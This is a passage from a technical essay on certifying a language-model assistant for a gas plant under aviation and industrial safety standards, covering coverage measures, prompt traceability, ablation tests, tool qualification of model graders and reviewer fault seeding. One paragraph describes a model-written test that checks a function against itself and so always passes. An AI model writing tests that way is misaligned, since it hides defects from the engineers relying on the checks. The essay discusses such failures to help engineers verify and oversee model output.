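The code gives SHUTDOWN if A or B is true. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. A test with only A true and a test with neither true would achieve that, but they would also pass if the code for B didn't work at all. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough:

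| Test | Readings in the zone | A | B | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24%, 22%, 5% | True | False | SHUTDOWN |
| 2 | 24%, 8%, bypassed | False | True | SHUTDOWN |
| 3 | 24%, 8%, 5% | False | False | Not SHUTDOWN |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 3, and only B changes between tests 2 and 3. A test of a zone with readings of 24% and 22% and a third detector on bypass makes both A and B true. That test can't show the effect of either one, because making only one of them false leaves the label at SHUTDOWN.

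A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Hayhurst and colleagues report on the software of five avionics units, where most logical expressions had a single condition but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

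How much of this a developer has to do depends on the assurance level:

| Evidence | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from system to high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Links to low-level requirements and source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links from requirements to test cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
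| Decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MC/DC | Yes | No | No | No |

### A trace table for the gas plant

An engineer could draw up a similar record for the assistant in an afternoon. The requirements below include the new decision about bypassed detectors. The test numbers are invented.

| Requirement | Reason for it | Prompt line | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Give one of three labels | The display accepts no others | 2 | All |
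| R2. SHUTDOWN if two or more detectors in a zone read above 20% | Hazard: operator misses a growing leak | 3 | 1–60 |
| R3. The reading from a bypassed detector has no effect on the label | Hazard: a false zero hides a leak | 4 | 61–100 |
| R4. SHUTDOWN if one detector reads above 20% and another in the zone is on bypass | Hazard: a false zero hides a leak | None | 101–140 |
| R5. Explanation under 25 words | Operators' complaint | 5 | All |
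| None | None | 1 | None |

The table shows that nobody updated the prompt after the engineers chose SHUTDOWN for R4. It also shows that line 1, which tells the model it assists an operator, is an orphan. If the developer thinks the line improves the answers, the plant can record it as a derived requirement and give that as the reason. Otherwise someone should delete it and rerun the tests.

### What a link to a line proves

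In the trip's code, the link from R2 to the comparison reflects how the software works, because the processor executes the comparison, and if a programmer deletes it, the valve no longer closes at the right time. The link from R3 to line 4 records only that somebody wrote line 4 with R3 in mind.

The model might handle bypassed detectors correctly without line 4. Its training text probably included maintenance manuals, and the event record may contain the word "bypassed", so a capable model could work out that the reading means nothing. The model might also get such events wrong with line 4 in place, because another line or an operator's note affected the scores more. The trace table would look the same in both cases.

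In machine learning, "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", according to a report for Europe's aviation regulator that Zietsman quotes. Zietsman therefore proposes only a weaker link for prompts, from each claim to some means of checking it. Villamizar and colleagues list tracing prompts to the outputs models produce from them among the open research questions.

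DO-178C already has a rule for a much smaller version of this problem. A compiler sometimes adds instructions that do not correspond directly to any statement in the source code. Pothon explains that at Level A, developers must do additional verification to establish that those instructions are correct. A compiler might add a few instructions, but in the assistant nearly everything that turns an event into a label is in the weights, and the prompt contributes about 60 tokens, so the additional verification would be most of the work.

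Models often meet requirements that their prompts don't state. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, then checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that came from real developers' prompts, the figure was 65.2%, so a trace table for those prompts would have linked many lines to behaviour that the models produced even without those lines.

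Models also failed to follow requirements that were in the prompt. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o, and compliance with "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3%, although it didn't obviously conflict with the other instructions. A reviewer checking the prompt would still have marked that requirement as covered. GPT-4o and the other models in the study, o3-mini and versions of Llama 3, are now old. Newer models probably follow long lists better and meet more of the requirements that developers leave out, so it would be no easier to link a line in the prompt to a behaviour.

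### Deleting a line to see what changes

The most direct way to find out what line 4 does is to remove it and run the same tests again. Anthropic's staff did this when they traced a fall in quality to a length limit. Suppose the plant tries it on 200 events that involve a bypassed detector:

| | Right without line 4 | Wrong without line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with line 4** | 180 | 8 |
| **Wrong with line 4** | 4 | 8 |

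The complete prompt gets 188 events right and the shorter one 184. Both get 180 of the same events right, so line 4 wasn't needed for those. The line corrected eight other labels and made four wrong. If it made no difference on average, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. On a server with repeatable output, the 12 changed labels are real effects of deleting the line, but they are weak evidence of whether it will help with the next 200 events. The engineer has learned that the link from R3 to line 4 explains few of the correct labels, and that deleting the line would not clearly make the assistant worse.

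A larger test would settle the average effect of deleting a line but could still mislead, because that effect depends on what else is in the input. Suppose the event record also marks each bypassed detector "reading invalid". The assistant gets 95% of these events right with the marker, line 4 or both, and 40% with neither. An engineer who tested each deletion separately would see no change and might conclude that the plant can do without both, but removing both would be dangerous.

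The same difficulty arises in the decision "A or B". When both conditions are true, switching off one doesn't change the outcome, which is why the MC/DC tests start from cases where only one is true. A developer can do the equivalent by testing different combinations of lines and averaging the effect of each. Adding line 4 gains 55 percentage points when the input has no marker and nothing when it has one. The average is 27.5 points for line 4 and the same for the marker. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the credit for a joint result.

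Five lines can be present or absent in 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. With 200 events for each, the plant would need 6,400 runs, or about three and a half hours at two seconds a run. A prompt with 20 lines has more than a million combinations, so its developer would have to take a sample. Yang and colleagues did this by including each requirement in half of their prompts, alongside varying sets of other requirements. Leaving a requirement out lowered compliance with it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at most. Compliance also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

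Deleting line 4 also shortens the prompt and moves the later lines up, and either change could affect the scores. The engineer can compare this with replacing the line with a neutral sentence of similar length, though nobody can be sure that a sentence has no effect on a particular model. For all these reasons, line removal gives evidence about one full configuration and one set of events, and the plant has to repeat it after changing the model.

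### Tests for each requirement

The plant can also link each requirement directly to tests of the assistant's behaviour, without tracing it through the prompt line. This part of traceability works well for prompts because R2 means the same thing whether code or a language model carries it out, and a test case with two readings above 20% checks it in either system. The links that DO-178C keeps at Level D are also of this kind, running from system requirements to high-level requirements and from those to test cases.

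Each test has to distinguish the behaviour in question from others that give the same label. A zone with readings of 24% and 22% and a third detector on bypass is a poor test of R3, because R2 already makes the answer SHUTDOWN and a model that misunderstands bypasses would pass. A better test uses pairs of events that differ only in the bypassed detector's reading. If the label changes when that reading goes from 0% to 60%, the model is using a number it should disregard. A model that treats every bypassed detector as reading zero would still pass this test, but it would probably fail the tests for R4, because it would count only one high reading and so not shut down.

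Ordinary code can score labels, but requirements on explanations are harder to score, and developers often use a second language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues' judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time on average, which still means about one disagreement in 23 judgments. They suggest that inconsistent verdicts from a judge may be a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. Checking every requirement separately also takes a lot of computing. Their study of 60 requirements needed more than 1.5 million calls to language models.

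These tests show that the assistant behaved correctly on the events in the suite, but not why. In code, engineers can generalise from a few test readings because the same comparison handles every reading. Without a similar link between the test results and a mechanism, the plant has to rely on the number and variety of its test events.

### Outputs that ordinary code can check

A developer can get more evidence by asking the model for more than a label. The model might return a structured record with four fields: the label, the detectors above the threshold, the detectors on bypass and the number of the rule it applied. Ordinary code then compares the two lists of detectors with the sensor data. If the model lists detector 3 as working when the plant's records show it on bypass, the code rejects the answer and shows the operator the raw readings instead.

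This code has its own requirements, statements and decisions, so the usual links and coverage measures apply to it in full. It can guarantee that no label reaches the screen with a false list of bypassed detectors, but it can't establish that the model used the list to choose the label. The rule number is also an output of the model, which could write "rule 4" next to a label it would have chosen without line 4.

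If the code also chose the label, R2 and R4 would have a complete trace. The plant would then need the model only for text that code can't interpret, such as an operator's note about a smell near a pump, and the checks don't cover that use.

### Explanations from the model and its weights

The 25-word explanation is itself model output, so it is not reliable evidence of which prompt lines the model followed. An operator who reads "Detector 3 bypassed, so its zero reading is disregarded" may still reasonably conclude that the assistant followed line 4. If the explanation comes after the label, it can't have influenced the label. An explanation that comes first can, because it becomes part of the input, but the model may still choose a label that contradicts it, as Yu and colleagues found with relevance grades.

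Engineers who have the model's weights can use attribution methods, which estimate how much each token in the input contributed to the score of a particular output. For one event, such a method might show that the word "bypassed" in line 4 strongly affected the score for SHUTDOWN. This wouldn't show that the model interpreted the sentence correctly, because "bypassed" could also have a large effect if the "not" were missing. Different methods can also rank the same tokens differently. Each result applies to only one event, and a plant that rents its model usually can't obtain these results.

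When the assistant mislabels a leak, both kinds of explanation can help an investigator choose which line or note to delete first. Deleting it then tests whether it contributed to the error. An assessor should be reluctant to accept either kind of explanation as proof of a link.

### Behaviour that no line requests

R4 has no line in the prompt, yet the assistant may pass all 40 tests. In code, a requirement with no implementation would normally fail its tests. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. One of their examples is a travel adviser whose prompt doesn't mention visas. Some versions of the model will remind a traveller about entry requirements and others won't, and a developer who tests only a few domestic trips won't notice the difference.

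The models in the study correctly filled in 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. R4 is conditional because it applies only when one detector is high and another is on bypass. The low rate for conditional requirements is a good reason to add the missing line, even if the current model passes its tests.

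Model updates also affected unstated requirements more. After an update, 5.9% of them lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated requirements. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them after every change, including the unstated ones.

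They do not recommend writing every requirement into the prompt, because long lists made the models follow each item less reliably. In one experiment, a search program selected which requirements to state and left out about half. This shortened the prompts by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy over all the requirements by 3.8%. A trace table for such a prompt would have many intentionally empty cells. Leaving out requirements this way is reasonable for product descriptions. In the gas plant, the average could improve while R4 gets worse, so the developer should treat the hazard-related requirements separately and leave one out only if the tests show that stating it does harm.

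Models also do things that no requirement covers. For example, the assistant might add "Open vent valve 7" to an explanation. No instruction in the prompt requires or forbids such advice, and a hurried operator might follow it. Under DO-178C, code with no requirement behind it is extraneous code. Pothon explains that developers must remove it or show that it is absent from the program that runs on the aircraft and that procedures will keep it out of future releases.

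Nobody can remove the ability to give advice about valves from a language model in this way. Further training might make such advice rarer, but the same weights contribute to both wanted and unwanted outputs. The developer could add a sixth line, "Do not recommend other actions", but this might change how the model responds to the first five, and the list of things to forbid has no obvious end.

DO-178C's treatment of deactivated code is a closer comparison. An aircraft program may contain functions that a particular customer hasn't bought, and the developer must have a mechanism that keeps them from adversely affecting the rest of the software. For the assistant, the mechanism could be code that lets through only the three labels and explanations that it assembles from approved phrases, so "Open vent valve 7" would never reach the operator. But the FAA notes that developers must also produce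 deactivated code to DO-178C's standards, and the supplier of a general-purpose model has not built the model to them.

### Why prompts have no agreed measure of coverage

Structural coverage depends on being able to identify parts of the program that a test did not exercise. The model reads all five lines of the prompt for every event, so a single test would achieve the equivalent of 100% statement coverage, which would make the figure useless. The figure would also exclude the weights, which are the part most likely to contain behaviour that nobody requested.

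Instead, a developer could count the requirements that have tests. DO-178C calls for this at every level from A to D, and it works for prompts, but it can't detect unrequested behaviour. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that structural coverage exists partly because tests of requirements alone cannot confirm that the code does nothing beyond those requirements.

Counting combinations of inputs shows in more detail what the suite tests. If each of three detectors in a zone can be low, high or on bypass, there are 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 situations, and the plant can check that its suite includes all of them. With 40 events for each, the suite would have 1,080 events. This is a sensible minimum for the sensor data. It doesn't help with operators' notes, which have no finite list of states, and a model may still treat two events in the same situation differently.

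Another measure comes from mutation testing, in which programmers insert small faults into code and count how many the tests detect. An engineer could make 20 faulty copies of the prompt, one with the "not" deleted from line 4, one with "two" changed to "three" in line 3, and 18 with similar changes. Running 1,080 events through each copy would take 12 hours at two seconds a run. If the tests still pass without the "not", either the tests for bypassed detectors are weak or the model's behaviour doesn't depend on line 4. The score depends heavily on which faults the engineer thinks of, and it measures sensitivity to the wording rather than the safety of the labels.

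For neural networks, researchers have proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that a set of tests activates beyond some threshold. Measuring it requires access to the weights. Its main weakness is that a unit doesn't correspond to a requirement in the way that a branch of code can. An engineer can read an unexercised branch and decide whether to write a test, add a requirement or delete the branch, but usually can't tell which of these to do for an inactive unit.

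The limit on testing aircraft software is partly a convention. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes coverage as an agreed point at which to stop testing, which could otherwise go on indefinitely. The gas plant and its assessor could also agree on a stopping point, such as testing all 27 situations and detecting at least 18 of the 20 damaged prompts, but they would have a weaker argument for it. In code, full coverage by requirements-based tests means that the tests have exercised every part of the program to the required degree. The plant's tests, however, could meet both targets without ever producing the conditions in which the model recommends opening a valve.

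## Tool qualification: when the language model counts as a tool

The gas plant's tests depend on the programs that run and score them. Suppose a second language model grades the assistant's explanations, and it passes one that describes detector 3 as working when it is on bypass. The record will show a correct answer, and nobody is likely to look at it again. Safety standards address this risk through tool qualification, which requires a developer to produce evidence that a tool can be trusted where nobody checks its output.

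### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires. In the talk *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (2015), avionics engineer Cofer explains that qualification aims to ensure the tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. ISO 26262 has a very similar condition.

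A compiler can easily put an error into an aircraft's software, but most projects do not qualify their compilers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that engineers verify the compiler's output when they test the finished program. Whether a tool needs qualification therefore depends more on whether someone would notice its errors than on how often it makes them.

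Qualification also applies to only one use of the tool, because DO-178C defines it as a way to obtain credit for a tool on a specific airborne system. A vendor therefore cannot sell a language model already qualified for every project. The vendor can sell a package of evidence, but each buyer has to show that the evidence fits its own project.

DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
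2. The tool automates verification, so it could miss an error, and the developer uses its result to justify skipping some other work as well.
3. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, but the developer skips only the work that the tool does.

Lawford's *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards* gives an example of criterion 2 in which a tool proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and the developer then decides not to run unit tests. If the developer ran them anyway, the tool would fall under criterion 3. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) explains that DO-178C relies on a series of filters to catch errors, and that using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them.

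A companion document, DO-330, sets out what a developer must do at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the criterion and on the assurance level of the software:

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, with other work skipped too (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
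| Miss an error, with no other work skipped (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives, TQL-4 has 38 and TQL-5 has 14. For language models, the step from TQL-5 to TQL-4 matters most. At TQL-5, the user can treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was built. From TQL-4 upwards, according to Cofer, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software.

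IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes, and UL's *IEC 61508 Why tool qualification* (2024) gives examples of each. T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the executable code. T2 tools, such as static analysers and programs that measure test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. For T2 and T3, clause 7.4.4.5 requires an assessment of how much the project relies on the tool and how its failures could affect the software. The developer has to take measures against any such failures the assessment finds.

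ISO 26262 sets a tool's confidence level (TCL) from two ratings, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). Tool impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction could not introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, for high confidence that the malfunction would be prevented or caught, to TD3, for low confidence. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. For a TI2 tool, TD2 leads to TCL2 and TD3 leads to TCL3. Better checks later in the project can therefore lower the level without any change to the tool.

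None of these schemes was written with language models in mind. A draft standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. Until such guidance is in force, developers have to fit language models into the existing classes. A model could have several jobs in a project like the gas plant, and the likely classes differ:

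| Job | DO-178C | Level if nobody checks the output | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the prompt in the control room | Not a tool | None | Not a tool |
| Writing product code from a prompt | Criterion 1 | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | T3 |
| Grading outputs in the evaluation suite | Criterion 3, sometimes 2 | TQL-5, sometimes TQL-4 | T2 |
| Rewriting the prompt automatically | Criterion 1 | TQL-1 to TQL-4 | T3 |

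The three tools in this table would all have TI2 under ISO 26262, so their confidence level would depend on the later checks.

### The model in the control room

The model that labels events in the plant is part of the running system, whereas IEC 61508's tool classes cover offline support tools. The developer therefore needs the evidence that the standards require for product software, including third-party software. The model is somewhat like a compiler in that it turns a developer's text into behaviour, but a compiler finishes its work before the equipment ships, so engineers can test what it produced. The model produces a new output for every event, and the operator may act on it before anyone else sees it.

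The same model would count as a tool if a developer used it only during development. It could propose a label for each of the 27 situations in a three-detector zone, and an engineer could check every label against the requirements, which would take 81 minutes at three minutes a label. Ordinary code in the plant would then look up the approved labels. The model would be a criterion 1 tool, but it would need no qualification because its output would be fully verified. This approach doesn't work for operators' notes, because nobody can list every possible note in advance.

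### Models that write product code

*Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes a framework in which a fixed prompt gives the model the role of "specialized AI assistant for safety-critical automotive code generation". This wording may improve the code, but it adds no evidence that the tool is reliable.

A developer who wanted to put code written by the model into Level A software without reviewing it would have to qualify the model at TQL-1. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of a conventional program that generates source code from diagrams, which needs TQL-1 if nobody checks the code against the diagrams. Pothon describes how a developer would qualify such a program. Its requirements state every rule for translating a part of the diagram into code, reviewers check that the rules are correct, and tests show that the program follows them.

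A language model has no such list of rules. Its ability to write code comes from training, and even a cooperative supplier could not write the rules down. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a set of slides from a company that develops AI software for this kind of engineering, describes the DO-330 levels as "currently not feasible for LLMs". Models have since become much better at programming, but that doesn't supply the main thing missing at TQL-1 to TQL-4, which is evidence about how the tool was specified and built.

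Most developers would not need this evidence, because they have to review and test the product's code anyway. If a model writes the comparison and the count for a software trip, engineers can check the code against R2 and R4 and run the tests, as they would for a colleague's code. They can also automate some of the checking. Cofer suggests qualifying a code verifier at TQL-5 instead of a code generator at TQL-1, and thinks that even a qualified code generator saves its user little work.

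The code is then the approved item, and the prompt that produced it matters much less. The company should still record which files came from a model. Seres calls for full traceability of AI-generated material and for a record of whether anyone has reviewed it. Without that record, a draft that an engineer meant to check later can end up in a release.

### Models that grade test results

The grader is the most promising candidate for qualification, because TQL-5 requires nothing from the tool's developer. The plant would write tool operational requirements, which describe what the tool must do for this project. For example, the grader might have to reject any explanation that names the wrong detector or recommends an action other than the label. The plant would then install the grader, test it against these requirements, and show that they cover everything the evaluation suite needs from it.

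The test set has to contain many bad explanations, because good ones can't show whether the grader misses errors. By the same arithmetic as for the assistant's labels, 299 correct rejections in a row would support a miss rate below 1% for bad explanations like those in the test set. The set also needs good explanations, because a grader that rejected everything would catch every bad one.

A general-purpose model could pass such tests, but other parts of TQL-5 are harder to meet. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists the information that the plans must contain even at this level, including any means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic. A grader that runs on the plant's own server and gives repeatable output could probably satisfy an assessor on this point, but a hosted grader might not.

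The plant also has to study the tool's known problems and decide whether they affect its own use. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without information from the vendor. The vendor of a conventional static analyser might report that version 4.2 misses a certain fault in nested loops, so the user can avoid nested loops or check them by hand. A model supplier can warn that the model sometimes makes mistakes but usually can't say which explanations will trigger them. The assessor would have to accept an operational requirement that includes an error rate, such as missing no more than 1% of wrong detector numbers.

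The level can rise if the plant relies on the grader for more than grading. Suppose the team planned a trial in which operators read the explanations on a simulator, but cancels it because the grader found no problems. The grader now falls under criterion 2. In aircraft software at Level A or B, it would need TQL-4. Its requirements would then have to describe every function in the tool, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model does. Pothon points out that a developer in this position can fall back to TQL-5 and claim less credit, which here would mean holding the trial after all.

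DO-330 also allows a slower route based on service history. The plant could use the grader at TQL-5 for some time and record what the operators' trials find. If the trials never find an error that the grader missed, the plant could propose dropping them. But this history applies to only one version of the grader, which the supplier may retire before the history is long enough.

A model that writes tests can hide errors in much the same way. In an example from Seres, an engineer has a model generate a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected temperature by calling the same function, so it always passes, even if the conversion is wrong. A careful reviewer would notice this in a single test but might miss it among 500.

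### Programs that rewrite prompts

In Dingler's small experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote an instruction and kept the version that led to the most correctly graded tickets. If the gas plant used such a program on its five lines, the selected text would go into the product, so the program could introduce an error. That puts it under criterion 1 and in class T3. Because a language model proposes the wording, the program has the same problem with TQL-1 to TQL-4 as a model that writes code.

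The plant would have to verify the winning prompt instead. A reviewer can spot a missing "not" in a five-line prompt, but can tell little from reading it about how often the labels will be right, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. The plant has to run those tests on events that it has never given the program.

A grader inside this loop also has more influence than it would have at the end of the project. If it tends to give high marks to explanations that sound confident, the program may settle on a wording that makes the assistant leave out bypassed detectors, because mentioning them sounds hesitant. Since the grader's bias can shape the product in this way, and IEC 61508's class T3 includes tools that contribute only indirectly to the executable code, an assessor could reasonably move the grader from T2 to T3. Using people, or a very different grader, for the final test would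 reduce the risk.

DO-330 also has rules for tools that help make other tools, which would apply if the program rewrote the grader's prompt. A tool that could introduce an error into the grader would normally need the same qualification level as the grader. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that this requirement does not apply if the finished tool needs only TQL-5. The plant could therefore tune the grader's prompt with any software, as long as the finished grader passes its own tests.

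### Configuration or operational requirement?

The grader also has a prompt, perhaps "Reject the explanation if it names a detector that is not in the event record." This reads like an operational requirement, and a developer might give it to the assessor as one. The test would then compare the grader with its own instructions, so it would not reveal that somebody forgot to mention bypassed detectors. As with the assistant, the plant should write the requirements in a separate document and treat the prompt's wording as part of the tool's configuration, along with the weights and settings, so that any edit to the wording counts as a change to the tool.

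When a language model writes code, the developer has to separate the standing instruction from the input for each task. The standing instruction describes the model's role, stays the same from task to task, and belongs to the configuration. An input for one task might be "Close the valve if two or more detectors in one zone read above 20%." Engineers need to review that sentence as a requirement, just as they review the input files that give a conventional code generator its low-level requirements.

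Some uses of language models leave no such record. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gave Claude a small engineering model of a vehicle that had to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres, and asked why the designers had chosen 10 metres. Claude answered correctly that the file contained no justification, and that the stop would need a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can provide on any road. Ji is concerned that this reasoning came from Claude's training and not from the file. Another version of the tool or another prompt could produce a different answer, and the file would not help anyone decide which was right. A safety analyst who relies on an answer like this should at least store the prompt and the model version with it.

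### When the supplier updates a qualified tool

Qualifying a grader takes effort, so the plant will want to keep using it. DO-330 distinguishes between reusing a tool unchanged, changing the environment in which it runs, and changing the tool itself. The FAA's circular calls for a tool change impact analysis in the last two cases. Applied to the grader, the cases might look like this:

| Event | DO-330 case | Work for the plant |
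|---|---|---|
| Another project uses the same grader for the same purpose | Unchanged tool | Confirm that the version, requirements and environment match and that the required level is no higher |
| The plant moves the grader to a new server | Changed environment | Show that the earlier tests still represent how the grader runs |
| The supplier replaces the weights | Changed tool | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected tests |
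| An engineer edits the grader's prompt | Changed tool | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected tests |
| The plant starts grading maintenance reports | New operational requirements | Write the requirements and test the grader against them |

Pothon considers the rule for a changed environment probably the most important of the three, because it lets the user deal with a new workstation without involving the tool's developer. The rule works less well with a hosted model, because a customer who notices different verdicts may not be able to tell whether the supplier changed the environment or the model.

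The customer can't assume that nothing changed, either. As Zietsman reads DO-330, an earlier qualification lapses unless the applicant demonstrates that it still holds. A plant would have trouble claiming that the model is unchanged if it uses a model alias or a supplier that doesn't announce updates.

Conventional tools have a milder version of the problem. Developers are still adding to ESBMC, a program that looks for software faults by mathematical analysis. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program, each release that changes what it can do may require a new qualification. But ESBMC's developers can compare the source code of two releases and identify the functions they changed. An engineer can't determine which tests are safe to skip by comparing two sets of model weights, so the plant would have to repeat all of them.

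Requalifying a new version of the grader at TQL-5 is less work than it sounds. If the test set has 600 explanations with recorded verdicts and the grader takes two seconds for each, running the set takes 20 minutes. The plant would still need to check the other TQL-5 objectives and get the assessor's agreement. A new version of a code-writing model does not require requalification if engineers verify everything it writes.

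Zietsman would extend the same idea from tools to system prompts. Each prompt would come with a list of the events that end its approval, a deadline for review even if none of them occurs, and the name of the person responsible. For the gas plant, the events could include a new model version and a new type of detector. Zietsman presents this as an analogy, since DO-330 does not cover a product's prompt. The practice would still prevent a prompt from staying in service for years because nobody had a reason to open the file.

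### Checking the output instead

General-purpose models can rarely meet TQL-1 to TQL-4, so most developers will try to avoid qualification by verifying the output. Pothon explains that they can combine reviews, analyses and other tools, as long as these satisfy every objective that applies to the output. EASA (2026) takes a similar position in a non-binding discussion paper that it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It proposes a risk-based filter for AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. Under this filter, a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without this verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

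This exemption is much more useful for some jobs than for others. Developers have to verify code whether or not a model wrote it, so the model still saves the time of writing it. A grader would save the plant no work under this exemption, because the Forum for Aeronautical Software specifies that, for tools under criteria 2 and 3, the check must include confirming the activity that the tool replaced. A person would have to read every explanation and reach a verdict. Checking a sample of verdicts is sensible, but it counts as evidence for qualifying the grader at TQL-5, not as full verification.

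A second language model could check the first. Long before language models were common, experts disagreed about whether tools that check each other need qualification. Lawford considers two conventional programs that check the same design and must agree, and concludes that a literal reading of DO-330 and ISO 26262 seems to require neither to be qualified. Cofer thinks at least one probably does need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017) partly settles the question. Using two different tools is not a substitute for qualification, but it can change whether a tool needs qualification and at what level.

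The answer depends largely on whether both tools could make the same mistake. Pothon lists separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches as ways to prevent this, and warns about shared components. Two language models from different suppliers have separate teams, but they use similar methods and have probably learned from much of the same text. If both misread "bypassed" in the same kind of event, their agreement is very little evidence that they are right. Suppose each misses 5% of errors. If the misses were independent, both would miss one error in 400. If the second model missed half of the errors the first missed, both would miss one in 40.

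A checker that works on a different principle is much stronger. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* for model checkers, complex programs that analyse designs mathematically. The model checker also writes out a proof of its result, and a separate, simpler program checks the proof. The developer qualifies only the proof checker. This could also work for a language model that writes code together with a proof that the code meets its requirement, because the proof is checked the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. Someone still has to state the requirement in mathematical form, which is easy for R2 but very hard for a requirement such as "the explanation is clear to an operator under stress".

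### How much can reviewers check?

Where no such checker exists, the exemption relies on people to review the output, and the volume becomes a problem. An engineer who can carefully review 150 lines of code an hour needs 20 hours for 3,000 lines, which a model may have written in a few minutes. A manager who bought the model to save time will be tempted to shorten the reviews, and then the output is no longer fully verified.

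Reviewers also get used to a tool that is usually right. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a study of language models in safety-critical engineering, warns of over-reliance, but also of engineers who reject useful output without good reason. It sorts uses by how autonomously the model works, how much its output matters and how observable that output is. Seres, whose company sells a product for managing these risks, adds that reasoning models are very good at convincing people that their output is correct. The concern is still reasonable. A colleague's untidy code gives a reviewer hints about where to look, whereas a model's mistakes may be as neatly written and commented as the rest of its code.

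EASA recognises the same problem in the paper that contains its exemption, warning that people may trust an AI system too much or too little and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An assessor who takes both points seriously should want evidence that the reviewers find errors, not just a signature on each file.

A company can measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting some. Suppose an engineer secretly adds 20 faults to the 3,000 lines, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with seven real ones. They appear to find about 70% of faults, so the code probably had about ten real ones, of which about three remain. The estimate is rough, and it will be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to spot than the model's own. It would still give the assessor a better reason to accept the review than the number of hours the engineers spent on it.

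## What the newer rules for AI components require of prompts

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 all date from 2018 or earlier, before anyone proposed using a language model in a control room. Regulators and standards bodies have since begun to write rules for AI components, but most are still drafts or advice. As of December 2026, none of them obliges the gas plant to control its prompt, although the European Union's AI Act may from December 2027.

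### Four documents for aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in setting rules for AI components. EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and people monitor it remotely or not at all. In an aircraft, the gas-plant assistant would be at Level 1B, which covers systems that help a person choose a decision or action.

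Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, gives guidance for the first two levels. It is advisory, and describes what EASA is likely to expect of applicants until there are rules. EASA took the first step towards rules in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

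In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. These documents mainly concern AI inside a product or service, and EASA has proposed a separate filter for AI tools.

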